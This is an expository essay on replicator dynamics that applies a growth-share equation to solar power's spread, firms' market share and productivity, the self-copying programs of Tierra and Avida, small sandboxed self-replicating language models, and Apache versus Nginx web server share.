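A single year is a poor basis for estimating the slope, especially 2025, when solar output grew by 30%, its highest rate in eight years. The IEA's mid-year forecast for 2026, reported in Xinhua's *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source* (2026), is for solar output to rise by around 600 terawatt-hours, about as much as in 2025, and for electricity demand to rise by 3.6%. These figures imply that the log-odds of solar's share will rise by about 0.18 in 2026.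 At that rate, solar would supply half of all electricity in 2038.

A constant gain in log-odds also requires larger additions every year. If total demand grows by 3% a year, solar output would have to be rising by about 3,300 terawatt-hours a year when solar's share passes 50%, five times the record increase of 2025. Factories might be able to make enough panels, but this growth also requires connecting them to the grid and finding uses for the electricity.

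Most of that electricity arrives around midday. As solar spreads, it lowers the price of electricity during the hours when it produces most, so each new panel earns less. Energy economists call this *cannibalisation*. It is negative frequency dependence, as in Hawk–Dove, and it could make solar's share settle well below 100%.

Batteries weaken this effect by storing electricity for other hours. Their cost fell by 20% in 2024 and by 45% in 2025, and Ember estimates that the batteries installed in 2025 could shift 14% of that year's new solar generation away from midday. Chile and Australia installed enough to shift more than half of theirs. Ember's worldwide estimate for 2026 is 34% (Sánchez Molina, 2026, *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says*). Solar and batteries therefore need to spread together, and a curve fitted to solar alone does not show whether they will.

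The cost of borrowing also limits how much solar power is built. The owner of a solar plant pays almost all its costs at the beginning, whereas the owner of a gas plant pays for much of the fuel later. High interest rates therefore hurt solar more, and rates are highest in many of the poorer countries where demand for electricity is growing. Such a country may build few solar plants even if it has plenty of sunshine and cheap panels.

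#### Fitting a curve before the midpoint

Mercure notes that fitting an S-shaped curve reliably requires data from beyond the point of fastest growth. Even a long and accurate record of solar power's early rise would therefore not be enough to predict where it will level off, and the same is true of a new word.

Early data are little help in estimating the ceiling on a technology's share, as solar power shows. Two curves fitted to solar's shares of the world's electricity in 2024 and 2025, one with a ceiling of 100% and the other with a ceiling of 30%, give similar shares for 2026 (11.0% and 10.8%) but very different ones for 2035 (54% and 27%). Sánchez Molina reports that solar supplied more than 10% of the world's electricity in the first half of 2026, which is consistent with both curves. Fisher and Pry's formula avoids the problem only by assuming that the ceiling is 100%.

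### Which assumptions matter most

A model like FTT is meant to calculate the future slope from costs, lifetimes and building times instead of extending the past one. The uncertainty is then in those inputs. Burton and colleagues varied 30 of them, half describing policies and half technology and markets. They ran FTT:Power 500 times with different combinations, then used the results to train *emulators*, statistical models that predict FTT:Power's output without running it. With the emulators, they could compare many thousands of possible futures.

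Cannibalisation caused the most variation in how much solar and wind capacity the world builds. Burton and colleagues assumed that a 1% increase in solar's market share could lower the relative value of its electricity by anything from 0.2% to 3.3%. They reached a similar conclusion when they narrowed this very wide range. The time needed to build plants and connect them to the grid also mattered a great deal, as the worked example suggests. A longer wait delays the income that the industry uses to expand, and because growth is proportional to the existing share, a smaller share now reduces growth in every later year.

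Solar was fairly resilient to most other inputs, including the withdrawal of American subsidies. Onshore wind was more sensitive to interest rates, fuel prices and demand. Solar's resilience supports the 2023 forecast's view that it has a lot of momentum, but doesn't support any particular date for it to become dominant.

The range of outcomes for an individual country can be so wide that a single forecast means little. Under current policies, India's power stations could emit between zero and 5,500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2050. Restricting new fossil-fuel plants by half reduced the top of that range to about 3,000 million tonnes. Policy therefore makes the outcome in the model both cleaner and more predictable, though Burton and colleagues warn that their wide input ranges may exaggerate this benefit.

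Varying the inputs cannot reveal errors in the equation itself, because the emulators reproduce any errors in FTT:Power. Burton and colleagues single out how the model represents investors' choices. FTT compares the costs of technologies, but critics of that approach say that investors in electricity markets look at expected profits, which also depend on future prices and on how much risk an investor will accept. Burton and colleagues adjusted the costs for cannibalisation to narrow this gap, but they think the model may still make renewables too attractive in some places. If so, the preference matrix F is wrong in the same direction in every run, and transitions could be slower than any of the 500 runs suggests.

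## Firms competing for market share

Here the variants are firms that sell similar products, and a firm's share is its fraction of the market. Researchers who study names or viruses have to infer fitness from growth. But firms publish accounts, so economists can work out how productive each firm is and then check whether the more productive firms gain share. The replicator equation can therefore be tested on firms, and it largely fails.

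### From productivity to market share

Fontanelli (2023), in *Theories of market selection*, traces the equation's arrival in economics to work on competing technologies, including a 1988 paper by Gerald Silverberg, Giovanni Dosi and Luigi Orsenigo. Stanley Metcalfe was among the first to apply it to firms, in 1994. A typical version is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ [1 + χ(aᵢ − ā)/ā]

Here aᵢ is the productivity of firm i, ā is the industry average weighted by market share, and χ is the strength of competition. Suppose two firms each have half the market, and their productivities are 10 and 20, so the average is 15. If χ is 0.6, the more productive firm's share grows by 0.6 × 5/15, or 20%, from 0.5 to 0.6. A low χ could mean that customers don't know which firm has the better offer, or that switching is expensive.

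Metcalfe's explanation for why efficient firms grow is that they make more profit and invest it. Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2019), in *Replicator dynamics in value chains*, set out the steps. All firms sell at the same price p, and firm i has a cost of Cᵢ per unit. If each firm's capacity grows at λ times its profit per unit, its growth rate is λ(p − Cᵢ). Subtracting the average growth rate gives

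dxᵢ/dt = λxᵢ(C̄ − Cᵢ)

where C̄ is the average cost. The price has dropped out. If λ is 0.05 and two firms have costs of 6 and 8, they grow by 20% and 10% a year at a price of 10. At a price of 7, the first grows by 5% and the second shrinks by 5%. The first firm's advantage is 0.1 per year in both cases.

If costs never change, the firm with the lowest costs eventually takes the whole market. Most models avoid this by letting firms innovate or new firms enter. Metcalfe also showed that, as in the general case, selection raises average productivity in proportion to the variance of productivity. The variance changes in proportion to the skewness, so if a few firms are far more productive than the rest, the industry's average productivity rises faster and faster at first.

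### An equation that cannot fail

If a firm's fitness is defined as the growth rate of its output, the replicator equation follows from the definition of market share. Fitter firms would then always gain share, even if customers chose firms at random. Cantner and colleagues start from this identity, and their equation becomes a claim about markets only when they replace growth with profit per unit.

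The same circularity arises whenever researchers estimate fitness from a record of shares. For example, the growth rate of the Alpha coronavirus variant describes its spread but does not explain it. Accurate forecasts or a straight line in log-odds can show that an advantage lasted, but not where it came from. Economists can test whether productivity or costs explain a firm's growth because they measure them separately from that growth. For this reason, they often use "fitness" to mean a firm's productivity or costs instead of its growth rate.

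Measured productivity is not completely separate from growth, however. The usual measure is value added per worker, where value added is sales minus the cost of materials and other inputs. If a product suddenly becomes fashionable and the firm meets the demand with its existing staff, the jump in sales raises its measured productivity, even though higher productivity did not cause the growth.

### Splitting productivity growth into parts

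An industry can become more productive because its firms improve or because better firms take share from worse ones. Suppose the two firms in the earlier example change as follows:

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity before | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Share before | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Productivity after | 11 | 20 | 16.4 |
| Share after | 0.4 | 0.6 | |

The average has risen by 1.4. Economists divide this gain into three parts:

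- **Within firms:** each firm's change in productivity times its old share, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- **Between firms:** each firm's change in share times its old distance from the average, −0.1 × (10 − 15) + 0.1 × (20 − 15) = 1.0
- **Joint:** each firm's change in share times its change in productivity, −0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = −0.1

The joint part is negative because the firm that improved also lost share, so its improvement now counts for less. (In the Price equation, the between part is the selection term, and the other two together are the transmission term.)

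The shares in the table come from the replicator equation with χ = 0.6. Under that equation, the between part equals χ times the variance in productivity divided by average productivity, here 0.6 × 25/15 = 1.0. A small between part in an industry with large differences in productivity therefore means χ is small. A large between part is weaker evidence for the theory, because productive firms may gain share for some other reason.

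Some economists use averages of the old and new values, which splits the joint part equally between the within-firm and between-firm parts. In the example, those parts become 0.45 and 0.95.

### Manufacturing firms in four countries

Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, applied this two-part split to 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, the UK and the US. The data ran from 2000 or 2001 to 2007. Productivity varied widely between firms, which gave selection plenty to act on. In a typical British industry, a firm one standard deviation above the average was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it.

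Yet movement of market share between firms contributed little to productivity growth. In the median industry, it accounted for 10% of growth in France, 9% in the US, 6% in the UK and −1% in Germany. A negative figure means that share moved towards less productive firms. Results for the same industry also varied between countries without any clear pattern. In textiles, the figure was 57% in France but negative in the other three countries.

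The calculation uses each firm's share of employment, not sales. These weights make the industry average equal total value added divided by total workers, but they are a weak measure of competition for customers, because a firm that wins customers while cutting staff gains market share and loses employment share. The calculation also leaves out entry and exit, because the data could not distinguish a firm that closed from one with missing records.

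#### Changes in productivity, not levels

To avoid the first problem, Dosi and colleagues also tested directly whether productivity predicts the growth of a firm's sales. In the median industry, productivity explained 19% of the variance in growth in France, 18% in Germany, 15% in the US and 14% in the UK. In every country, lasting differences between firms that the data did not identify explained more of the variance than productivity did.

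These percentages are higher than in earlier work. *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* (2010) found that growth among French and Italian firms was only weakly related to productivity or profitability, if at all. Productivity explained between 3% and 5% of the variance in growth. The 2010 study compared a firm's growth only with its productivity in the same year, whereas the 2015 study also included the previous year's productivity.

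When the previous year's productivity was included, this year's productivity had an effect of about +0.2 on growth and last year's had an effect of about −0.2. A firm that is 10% more productive than a rival in both years grows no faster than the rival, because the two effects cancel. A firm that has just become 10% more productive grows by about two percentage points more. When Dosi and colleagues separated the effect of productivity levels from the effect of changes in productivity, the changes accounted for nearly all of the explained variance.

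This is a more serious problem for the replicator equation than the low percentages. Luck strongly affects any one year's sales, so even real selection might explain little of the variance in annual growth. Luck tends to average out over time, while a steady advantage of 2% a year would almost triple a firm's odds in fifty years. But in the equation, this steady advantage comes from being more productive than average, and the data show almost no such effect. Even when growth and productivity were averaged over three or four years, productivity explained only about 10% of the variance in growth in France and the UK and 15% in Germany and the US.

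Even the apparent effect of productivity changes on firms' growth may be partly spurious, since a jump in sales can raise measured productivity. Dosi and colleagues tested whether past growth predicted later productivity and concluded that any bias probably exaggerates the influence of productivity. But their test used past growth, so it does not rule out a sudden rise in demand that affects both sales and measured productivity in the same year.

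Competition was not noticeably stronger in the UK and the US, despite their reputation for freer markets. In both countries, though, productivity explained a larger part of growth among firms with fewer than 250 employees than among larger ones.

### New firms in the United States

Established firms may have loyal customers or savings that protect them from competition, so selection might be easier to see among new ones. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed independent American businesses founded in 2004 through their first eight years. Their analysis of growth covered 863 firms in all sectors.

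The results closely resembled those for older manufacturers. Productivity explained 19% to 21% of the variance in sales growth. Nearly all of this again came from changes in productivity, while its level explained less than 1%.

Profitability explained only about 1.4%. This is evidence against Metcalfe's mechanism, in which efficient firms grow because they reinvest their profits. The mechanism may be weaker in new firms, since many can borrow or raise money from investors before they make a profit. But the 2010 study of established French and Italian firms did not find a strong link between profits and growth either.

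The level of productivity did matter for survival. In a typical year, 9.1% of the least productive fifth of new firms closed, compared with 4.3% of the most productive fifth. If firms stayed in the same fifth, this difference alone would increase the number of firms in the top group relative to the bottom group by about 5% per year. Dosi and colleagues left out firms that merged or were sold, because a sale is often a sign of success.

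So selection does act on firms' level of productivity through closures, which the four-country study could not measure. But this selection is far from strict, since about 13% of the firms that closed were in the most productive fifth, and more than 90% of the least productive fifth survived each year. Owners may keep a weak business going because they enjoy running it or have no better job to go to, and may close a good one because they have found a better job. Profitability had no significant effect on survival.

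### What customers compare

One reply to these results is that productivity is the wrong measure of fitness. Customers see a firm's product and price but not how much each worker produces, so an inefficient firm with an attractive product may do well.

Cantner, Krüger and Söllner (2010), in *Product Quality, Product Price, and Share Dynamics in the German Compact Car Market*, treated car models as the variants. They collected data on 635 compact cars sold in Germany between 2001 and 2006. For each model, they calculated how much engine power, fuel efficiency, luggage space and overall size a buyer got for the list price, compared with other models. They then tested whether models with above-average value gained market share.

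A model's score had no clear effect on the growth of its market share after one year, but it had a significant effect after two, three and four. According to the estimates, a model with a score 0.05 above the average would increase its share by about a third in two years and by 60% in four. The effect is substantial, because half of all models had scores within a range of about 0.09. It also comes from the initial level of fitness, which had no effect on growth in the studies of productivity.

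The fit is still loose, as the equation explained only 11% to 13% of the variance in share changes over two to four years, and this includes differences between brands and years. Opel and Renault lost share for reasons that the value scores do not capture. List prices also leave out discounts, which are common in car sales.

The effect is less certain because it was significant only when Cantner and colleagues multiplied a car model's advantage by its market share, as the replicator equation does. The value score by itself was never significant. The equation does predict that the same advantage moves more share for a popular car than for a rare one, but the multiplication also gives a few best-selling models a great deal of influence over the estimate.

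### Who competes with whom

The car study also differs from the others in looking at products that buyers might really choose between. The four-country study compared all the firms in broad industries. It notes that a Fiat 500 does not compete with an Audi A4, and neither competes with a Ferrari.

Suppose an industry consists of two separate markets of equal size, with average productivities of 10 and 30. A firm with a productivity of 12 in the first market is above that market's average and gains share, while a firm with a productivity of 28 in the second is below its market's average and loses share. Compared with the industry average of 20, the first firm is below average and the second is above it, so the equation seems to predict the opposite of what happens, although it holds within each market.

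This could also explain why changes in productivity matter but levels do not. A firm that improves from 10 to 12 moves ahead of its real competitors, whichever market it is in, so the change is informative even when comparing levels across the whole industry is not. Dosi and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, since testing it requires data on individual products. Until someone tests it, it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from selection within narrow markets and how much from jumps in sales that raise measured productivity.

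Fontanelli gives other examples of badly drawn industry boundaries. One official category of musical instruments contains both violins and guitars, although few buyers choose between the two. Exporters compete partly in other countries, against firms that are missing from the data. A company that makes many products is counted only in its main industry, even if it earns much of its money in others. The last two problems mainly affect large firms, which carry the most weight in an industry's average.

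### Weak firms with strong partners

A firm's success also depends on the other firms in its *value chain*, the series of businesses that turn raw materials into a finished product. In the model of Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini, each supplier sells to only one customer, and all the chains compete in the market for the finished product. Consider two chains, each with a supplier that makes parts and an assembler that turns them into the product:

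| | Supplier's cost | Assembler's own cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Chain 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Chain 1 has the lower total cost, so it gradually takes over the market. Its supplier takes over the parts market, although the other supplier was cheaper. If the chains started with equal shares, the average cost of parts rises from 2.5 to 3. Selection works as the equation predicts, but it acts on whole chains. An economist who studied only the suppliers would see the less efficient firm winning and might wrongly conclude that selection had failed.

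If the two best firms work together instead, the totals become 6 and 9. The gap between the chains is then three times as large, so the better chain gains share three times as fast. Pairing strong firms with weak ones therefore slows selection and makes it harder to see.

This result is easy to get in the model because suppliers never compete for customers. As a referee pointed out, a chain like this is equivalent to one firm that does every step itself. If firms in the model can switch partners, selection among suppliers returns. How often weak suppliers prosper in reality therefore depends on how hard it is for their customers to leave. Switching is costly when long-term partners have adapted their production to each other, as they often do.

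#### A test with 2,408 country-sectors

Mundt, Cantner and colleagues (2021), in *Market Selection in Global Value Chains*, tested the idea with trade data from 2000 to 2014. They could not get suitable data on firms, so they treated sectors of national economies as the competitors. Spanish drug manufacturing, for example, competes with drug manufacturing in other countries. The data cover 56 sectors in 43 countries, which gives 2,408 competitors.

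They measured productivity in two ways. The first was the usual value added per hour in the sector itself. The second was the value of the goods and services the sector sold to final consumers, divided by all the hours worked to produce them, including those at direct and indirect suppliers around the world.

| Median across sectors | Own productivity | Whole value chain |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in growth explained by productivity | 12% | 18% |
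| Productivity growth due to movement of share | 64% | 79% |

Suppliers' productivity growth also had a significant effect of its own in more than 96% of industries. The two exceptions were machinery repair and households that employ staff, which depended least on suppliers. This is good evidence that the link with suppliers is real.

The percentages in the second row are much less reliable than those in the first. In some sectors overall productivity hardly changed, so dividing by that change gives absurd figures. For retail trade, the contribution of movement between countries is −305% by one measure and 4,314% by the other. Mundt and colleagues report medians, which reduces the effect of these extreme values.

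Exchange rates may also explain part of the link, because the data are in US dollars. When a country's currency rises, the dollar value of its output and the measured productivity of its domestic suppliers can rise together, even if efficiency has not changed. Countries also differ in wages, tariffs and government policy far more than firms in one industry do, so it is unclear whether a study of individual firms would show a similar improvement.

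The main difficulty remains when suppliers are included. In the median industry, the productivity level of the whole supply chain explained only 4% of the variance in growth, while changes in that productivity explained 14%.

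## Programs that copy themselves

*Digital organisms* are short programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer. The variants are programs with different sequences of instructions. Researchers can read every program, trace its ancestors and restart a contest from identical conditions. They largely avoid the problems of economists, who can only estimate how efficient a firm is and cannot run the same market twice.

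The programs compete because memory and processor time are limited. A program's fitness is the rate at which it produces working copies.

### Tierra

An early system of this kind, Core World, failed in 1990 because its programs wrote code into each other until none of them could reproduce. The ecologist Thomas Ray avoided this in Tierra by letting each program write only to its own part of the memory. He started with a single program of 80 instructions in a memory with room for 60,000 (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*).

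Programs take short turns at the processor. If all turns are equally long, short programs have an advantage because they have less to copy. Once memory is 80% full, Tierra starts deleting programs. It usually deletes the oldest first, but programs that cause errors are deleted sooner.

Mutations arise mainly during copying. Tierra changes one bit at random for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so about 3% to 8% of the first program's copies contained a copying error. Tierra also makes occasional random changes elsewhere in memory, and some instructions now and then give a slightly wrong result.

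Selection for speed produced much faster programs. The original program took 839 processor steps to copy itself, but one descendant, with only 22 instructions, took 146. At the highest mutation rates, where at least half the programs mutated in each generation, the whole population often died out.

#### Parasites and their hosts

One mutation produced a 45-instruction program that lacked the code for copying. It could still reproduce by running the copying code of a host program, because Tierra lets programs run each other's code but not overwrite it. These parasites copied themselves faster than their hosts and spread while hosts were common. When hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from a host to use its code, so they caused errors and Tierra deleted them. The hosts then recovered. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that the two populations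 rose and fell in cycles like those of the Lotka–Volterra equations.

This is frequency dependence, but it cannot explain the cycles by itself. If the fitnesses of two variants depend only on their current shares, the replicator equation always moves a variant's share in the same direction from any given value. For example, a share that rises through 40% cannot later fall back through it. Something else must have contributed to the cycles in Tierra, perhaps the programs' positions in memory or the delay before Tierra deleted a failing parasite.

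In other runs, 79-instruction hosts appeared that resisted the 45-instruction parasite, and then a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could live off them. Another type of program took over the processor time of any parasite that used its code, which drove the parasites to extinction. Its descendants included programs that could reproduce only next to similar programs, and 27-instruction cheats later partly displaced these. Ray designed none of these relationships, and a replicator model of the original population could not have predicted them.

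Parasites may also have helped more kinds of host to survive. Ray switched mutation off and started a population with hosts of 20 sizes. Eight sizes were left after Tierra had executed 30 million instructions. When he added the parasite to the same starting population, 15 host sizes survived. This result would make sense if the parasite did most harm to whichever host was common, but it comes from a single comparison.

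### Avida

Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began developing Avida in 1993 to make such experiments easier to control and measure. Ofria and Wilke explain in *Avida* that each program has its own simulated processor and occupies one of a fixed number of places. A new copy usually replaces another program. Copying errors replace the correct instruction with a random one, with a probability the experimenter chooses. Every instruction is valid anywhere in a program, so the processor can still run a mutated program, even if the mutation has made it useless.

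Processor time is proportional to a program's *merit*, which goes up if the program performs calculations that the experimenter rewards. A program with a merit of 2 that needs 400 steps to copy itself therefore reproduces as fast as one with a merit of 1 that needs 200. The reward does not always produce what the experimenter wanted. Avida originally used such small numbers that guessing the answer often took less time than calculating it, and programs that guessed did well.

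Researchers can take a program out of the population and run it alone to measure its fitness. They can then do the same for every program that differs from it by one instruction. Avida normally uses 26 kinds of instruction, so a program with 100 instructions has 2,500 such neighbours. Biologists cannot test an animal this thoroughly. But the test leaves out other programs and competition for limited resources, so it gives the right fitness only if fitness does not depend on which other programs are present.

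In some experiments, a program's success does depend on how common its type is. Ofria and Wilke describe 30 runs with nine limited resources, each a reward for a different calculation. A resource became less valuable as more programs used it, and several types of program coexisted, including nine specialists in some runs. If the researchers removed a common type, it could always spread again from small numbers, which is negative frequency dependence, as in the Hawk–Dove game.

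### When the slower program wins

In an Avida experiment that Ofria, Wilke and three colleagues published in 2001, fast copying was not always enough to win. They took 40 programs that had already evolved in Avida and let each evolve for another 1,000 generations in two populations, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, give the rates as 0.5 and 2 mutations per copy. About 61% of copies have no mutation at the lower rate, and about 14% at the higher rate.

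In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers had the two programs in each of these pairs compete at different mutation rates, starting with equal numbers in a population of 3,600. The faster program won when mutations were rare, but in all 12 pairs the slower one won once the mutation rate was high enough. This switch happened at between about 0.9 and 3.6 mutations per copy, and in half the pairs at about 1.1 or less.

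The slower programs won because mutations did less damage to them. This property is called *mutational robustness*. Suppose a fast program makes 2.0 copies per generation and a slow, robust one makes 1.5:

| Program | Working copies when errors are few | Working copies when errors are many |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 95% of 2.0 = 1.90 | 50% of 2.0 = 1.0 |
| Slow | 98% of 1.5 = 1.47 | 80% of 1.5 = 1.2 |

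With many errors, the ratio of the slow program to its rival grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. If the two started in equal numbers, the slow program would outnumber its rival by about 9,000 to 1 after 50 generations, the length of contest that Comas and colleagues used.

The mutation rate at which the winner changes follows from the same reasoning. Let U be the average number of mutations per copy and d the probability that a mutation breaks the program. If mutations occur independently, a fraction exp(−Ud) of the copies work. A program that makes f₁ copies and a slower one that makes f₂ are then equally fit when

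U = ln(f₁/f₂) / (d₁ − d₂)

For example, if half of all mutations break the fast program and a fifth break the slow one, the slow program wins above ln(2.0/1.5)/0.3, or about 0.96, mutations per copy. This version treats every mutation as either fatal or harmless. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) allows for intermediate effects and derives the same reversal from the replicator–mutator equation.

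Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". The name comes from a picture in which height represents fitness and similar programs stand close together. A robust program stands on a low, flat hill, so a small change to it lowers its fitness only a little. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* (2011) argues against treating this as the opposite of survival of the fittest, because robustness is part of fitness. The objection is right if fitness means the rate at which a variant multiplies. By that measure, the slow program is the fitter one in the right-hand column of the table.

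#### How firm the result is

Comas and colleagues repeated the contests for the same 12 pairs and confirmed that the slower program can win. The exact mutation rates at which the winner changed were less reliable. Avida starts each contest by giving the programs random priorities for their first turn at the processor, and the 2001 experiment had used one set of priorities for all the contests of a pair. With new priorities for each contest, the average rate rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per copy. One pair's rate fell from about 3.5 to 0.5, and another pair showed no clear pattern.

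RNA viruses such as influenza are the main natural candidates for the effect. But Comas and colleagues doubt that these viruses mutate enough for slower strains to win this way, because they typically have about one mutation per copy or fewer.

High mutation rates generally seem to produce robust programs. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* (2008) reports this effect in Avida runs at three mutation rates. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (2024) reports that lethal mutations became rarer over time in a population of neural networks with a high mutation rate.

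### Language models that reproduce

In November 2026 the artificial-life researcher Arend Hintze asked whether language models can evolve in the same sense. Evolution by natural selection requires reproduction, inherited differences, and an effect of those differences on the number of offspring. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, compared several ways in which a model could reproduce. He tested most of them in a sandbox, using models with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million *weights*, the numbers that determine what a model does. (The largest models have many billions.)

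| What the offspring receives | Result |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the weights | Reproduces, but cannot evolve |
| An inherited text, from which it is trained afresh | Reproduces and evolves |
| The weights with random changes | Dies out, stops mutating or improves only slightly |
| The text and some of the parent's knowledge, through teaching | Copies the text well but loses much of the knowledge |

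In the second case, the copying errors in the text are the mutations. Hintze began with a model that copied its text exactly only 5.5% of the time and let a population of 100 compete for computing power. After 16 generations, 92% of copies were exact. Two mutations caused most of the improvement, and all 88 models in the last generation that could reproduce had inherited both. The population nearly died out, since for three generations only 7 to 12 of its 100 members could reproduce.

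In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to reproduce, regardless of whether their offspring worked. A mutant that hardly trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parental places in one generation. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. The mutant corresponds to the fast program in the table above, but with 0% of its copies working.

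Selection could also improve a skill. After 107 steps, one line of descent reached a perfect score in a simple game of catching and avoiding falling blocks. Mutations in that line fell mostly on the part of the text that controlled play, which left the rest of the model working. Parts of the text that did not affect reproduction decayed. Another line carried 100 facts of this kind, and 26 of them had changed after 300 steps.

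#### When copying becomes perfect

In Hintze's third method, offspring inherit slightly altered weights. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Their average score in the block game rose from 50% to only 57–60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations built up faster than selection could remove them.

Twelve populations at that rate survived because, in each, a mutation had disabled the step that altered the weights, so all later copies were exact. If only half of a model's offspring work, an otherwise identical model that copies itself perfectly has twice as many working offspring. The ratio of perfect copiers to the others then doubles every generation, so they grow from 1% of the population to a majority in seven generations.

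The long-term drawback is that adaptation stops once the fittest variant already present has taken over. Mutation cannot start again, because the offspring inherit the disabled step. The frozen populations could no longer produce a perfect player, which would have been more than 300 times as fit as a model that scored 60%. Hintze tried to prevent freezing by giving exact copies a fitness of zero, but all 80 populations in that test died out.

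Hintze notes that genetic drift and the resources needed for accurate copying keep mutation rates above zero in living things. In Tierra and Avida, the software that runs the programs introduces the copying errors, so selection can make programs more robust to errors but cannot eliminate them.

#### Why large models did not qualify

A large language model can reproduce easily if a computer copies its file, but the copies are identical, so selection has no differences to act on. People can supply variation by modifying the copies, but then the model is not reproducing by itself. Random changes to the weights could also supply variation, but they worked poorly even in tiny models.

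The remaining method is teaching, in which a new model learns from its parent's output. Hintze tested this for one generation with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest general-purpose language models. After about two days on a data-centre processor, the offspring copied the inherited text almost perfectly, but on standard tests it beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more. He estimates that training one generation of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

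## Software that people copy and modify

People copy and modify large language models every day, as they do web servers, programming languages and most other software, but Hintze's experiments suggest that language models do not yet evolve by copying themselves. To apply the replicator equation to software, we have to decide what to count.

| Variants | One unit of share | How a variant gains a unit |
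|---|---|---|
| Web servers | A website that runs the program | Someone sets up a site or switches an old one |
| Programming languages | A project in the language, or a programmer who uses it | Someone starts a project or learns the language |
| Families of AI models | A model that descends from the family's founder, or a download | Someone retrains or downloads a member of the family |

Fitness is the rate at which these units multiply. Two of the rows each list two possible units, and a variant can gain share by one measure while losing share by the other.

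New variants often begin as copies of old ones. Developers of open-source software publish their source code, so anyone can start a *fork*, a copy that then develops separately. Not all forks compete with the original project, because many developers make one only to prepare a change to offer back to it.

### Apache and Nginx

A web server is the program that sends a site's pages to visitors. In 2015 Apache was the most common one and Nginx was gaining on it. The table uses figures from W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of web servers* (2026). Other servers also compete, so the test for a constant advantage is whether the logarithm of the ratio of Nginx's share to Apache's follows a straight line over time.

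| 1 January | Nginx | Apache | ln(Nginx/Apache) | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 22.9% | 58.8% | −0.94 | |
| 2016 | 26.7% | 55.5% | −0.73 | +0.21 |
| 2017 | 32.1% | 50.9% | −0.46 | +0.27 |
| 2018 | 36.4% | 47.8% | −0.27 | +0.19 |
| 2019 | 40.7% | 44.6% | −0.09 | +0.18 |
| 2020 | 31.3% | 42.1% | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| 2021 | 32.6% | 35.1% | −0.07 | +0.22 |
| 2022 | 33.0% | 31.3% | +0.05 | +0.13 |
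| 2023 | 33.9% | 32.8% | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| 2024 | 34.1% | 30.5% | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| 2025 | 33.9% | 27.5% | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| 2026 | 33.3% | 24.5% | +0.31 | +0.10 |

For the first four years, Nginx had a fairly steady advantage of about 0.21 per year. If that had lasted, Nginx would have had four times as many sites as Apache by January 2026, but it had 1.36 times as many. By 26 July, W3Techs measured Nginx's share at 31.5% and Apache's at 23.1%, so the two were losing share at almost the same rate and the advantage was close to zero.

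Nginx lost 9.4 percentage points in 2020, just as a new row appeared for the server of Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for other people's websites. The new row started at 12.3%. Netcraft's *February 2021 Web Server Survey* (2021) reports that Cloudflare originally built its software around Nginx and gradually replaced it with its own. W3Techs had most likely been counting many sites that used Cloudflare as Nginx. People probably weren't going back to Apache, which also lost share that year.

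If we keep counting Cloudflare's server as part of the Nginx lineage, the log ratio to Apache rises from −0.94 in 2015 to 0.56 in 2022. That is again an average of 0.21 per year, though the yearly increase ranges from 0.13 to 0.31. From 2022 to 2026 the ratio rises by only 0.08 per year. So the advantage looks roughly constant for four years under one definition of the variant and for seven under the other, but not for the whole period under either. The better definition depends on the question. Someone tracing a security flaw in old Nginx code would want to include its descendants, but someone studying which product website owners choose would count them separately.

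#### Sites that run more than one server

W3Techs' percentages for July 2026 add up to about 111% because a website may use more than one server. Adding Cloudflare's share to Nginx's therefore counts some sites twice.

The count also misses other combinations of servers. W3Techs reads a label that the server sends with each page. If Nginx stands in front of Apache and passes requests to it, visitors may see only the Nginx label. *Nginx might have 33% market share, Apache isn't falling below 50%*, a reply to W3Techs on the blog ma.ttias.be, argues that the label alone is not enough to support claims about market share. Cloudflare makes the problem worse, because in October 2025 W3Techs recorded 99.1% of the sites behind Cloudflare's relay as using Cloudflare's server, whatever the owners ran on their own machines. If Apache's users sign up with Cloudflare more often than Nginx's users do,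 Nginx gains on Apache in the table without anyone replacing Apache.

The choice of unit also affects which variant appears most common. In early 2021, Nginx led in Netcraft's count of all sites, but Apache led by 2.4 percentage points among the million busiest sites and by 25.5% to 19.8% among "active" sites, a count that favours sites with their own content.

A few large companies can also change the totals. OpenResty, a server built on Nginx, lost 35% of its sites in Netcraft's *June 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026) and gained 49% in the *July 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026). The July gain raised the log of its site count by 0.40, four times Nginx's advantage over Apache in all of 2025. In 2021 Netcraft traced much of OpenResty's total to GoDaddy, which used the server for parked domains (addresses registered but not yet in use). A count in which one firm controls millions of sites does not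 meet the equation's assumption of a large population.

### Programmers who know several languages

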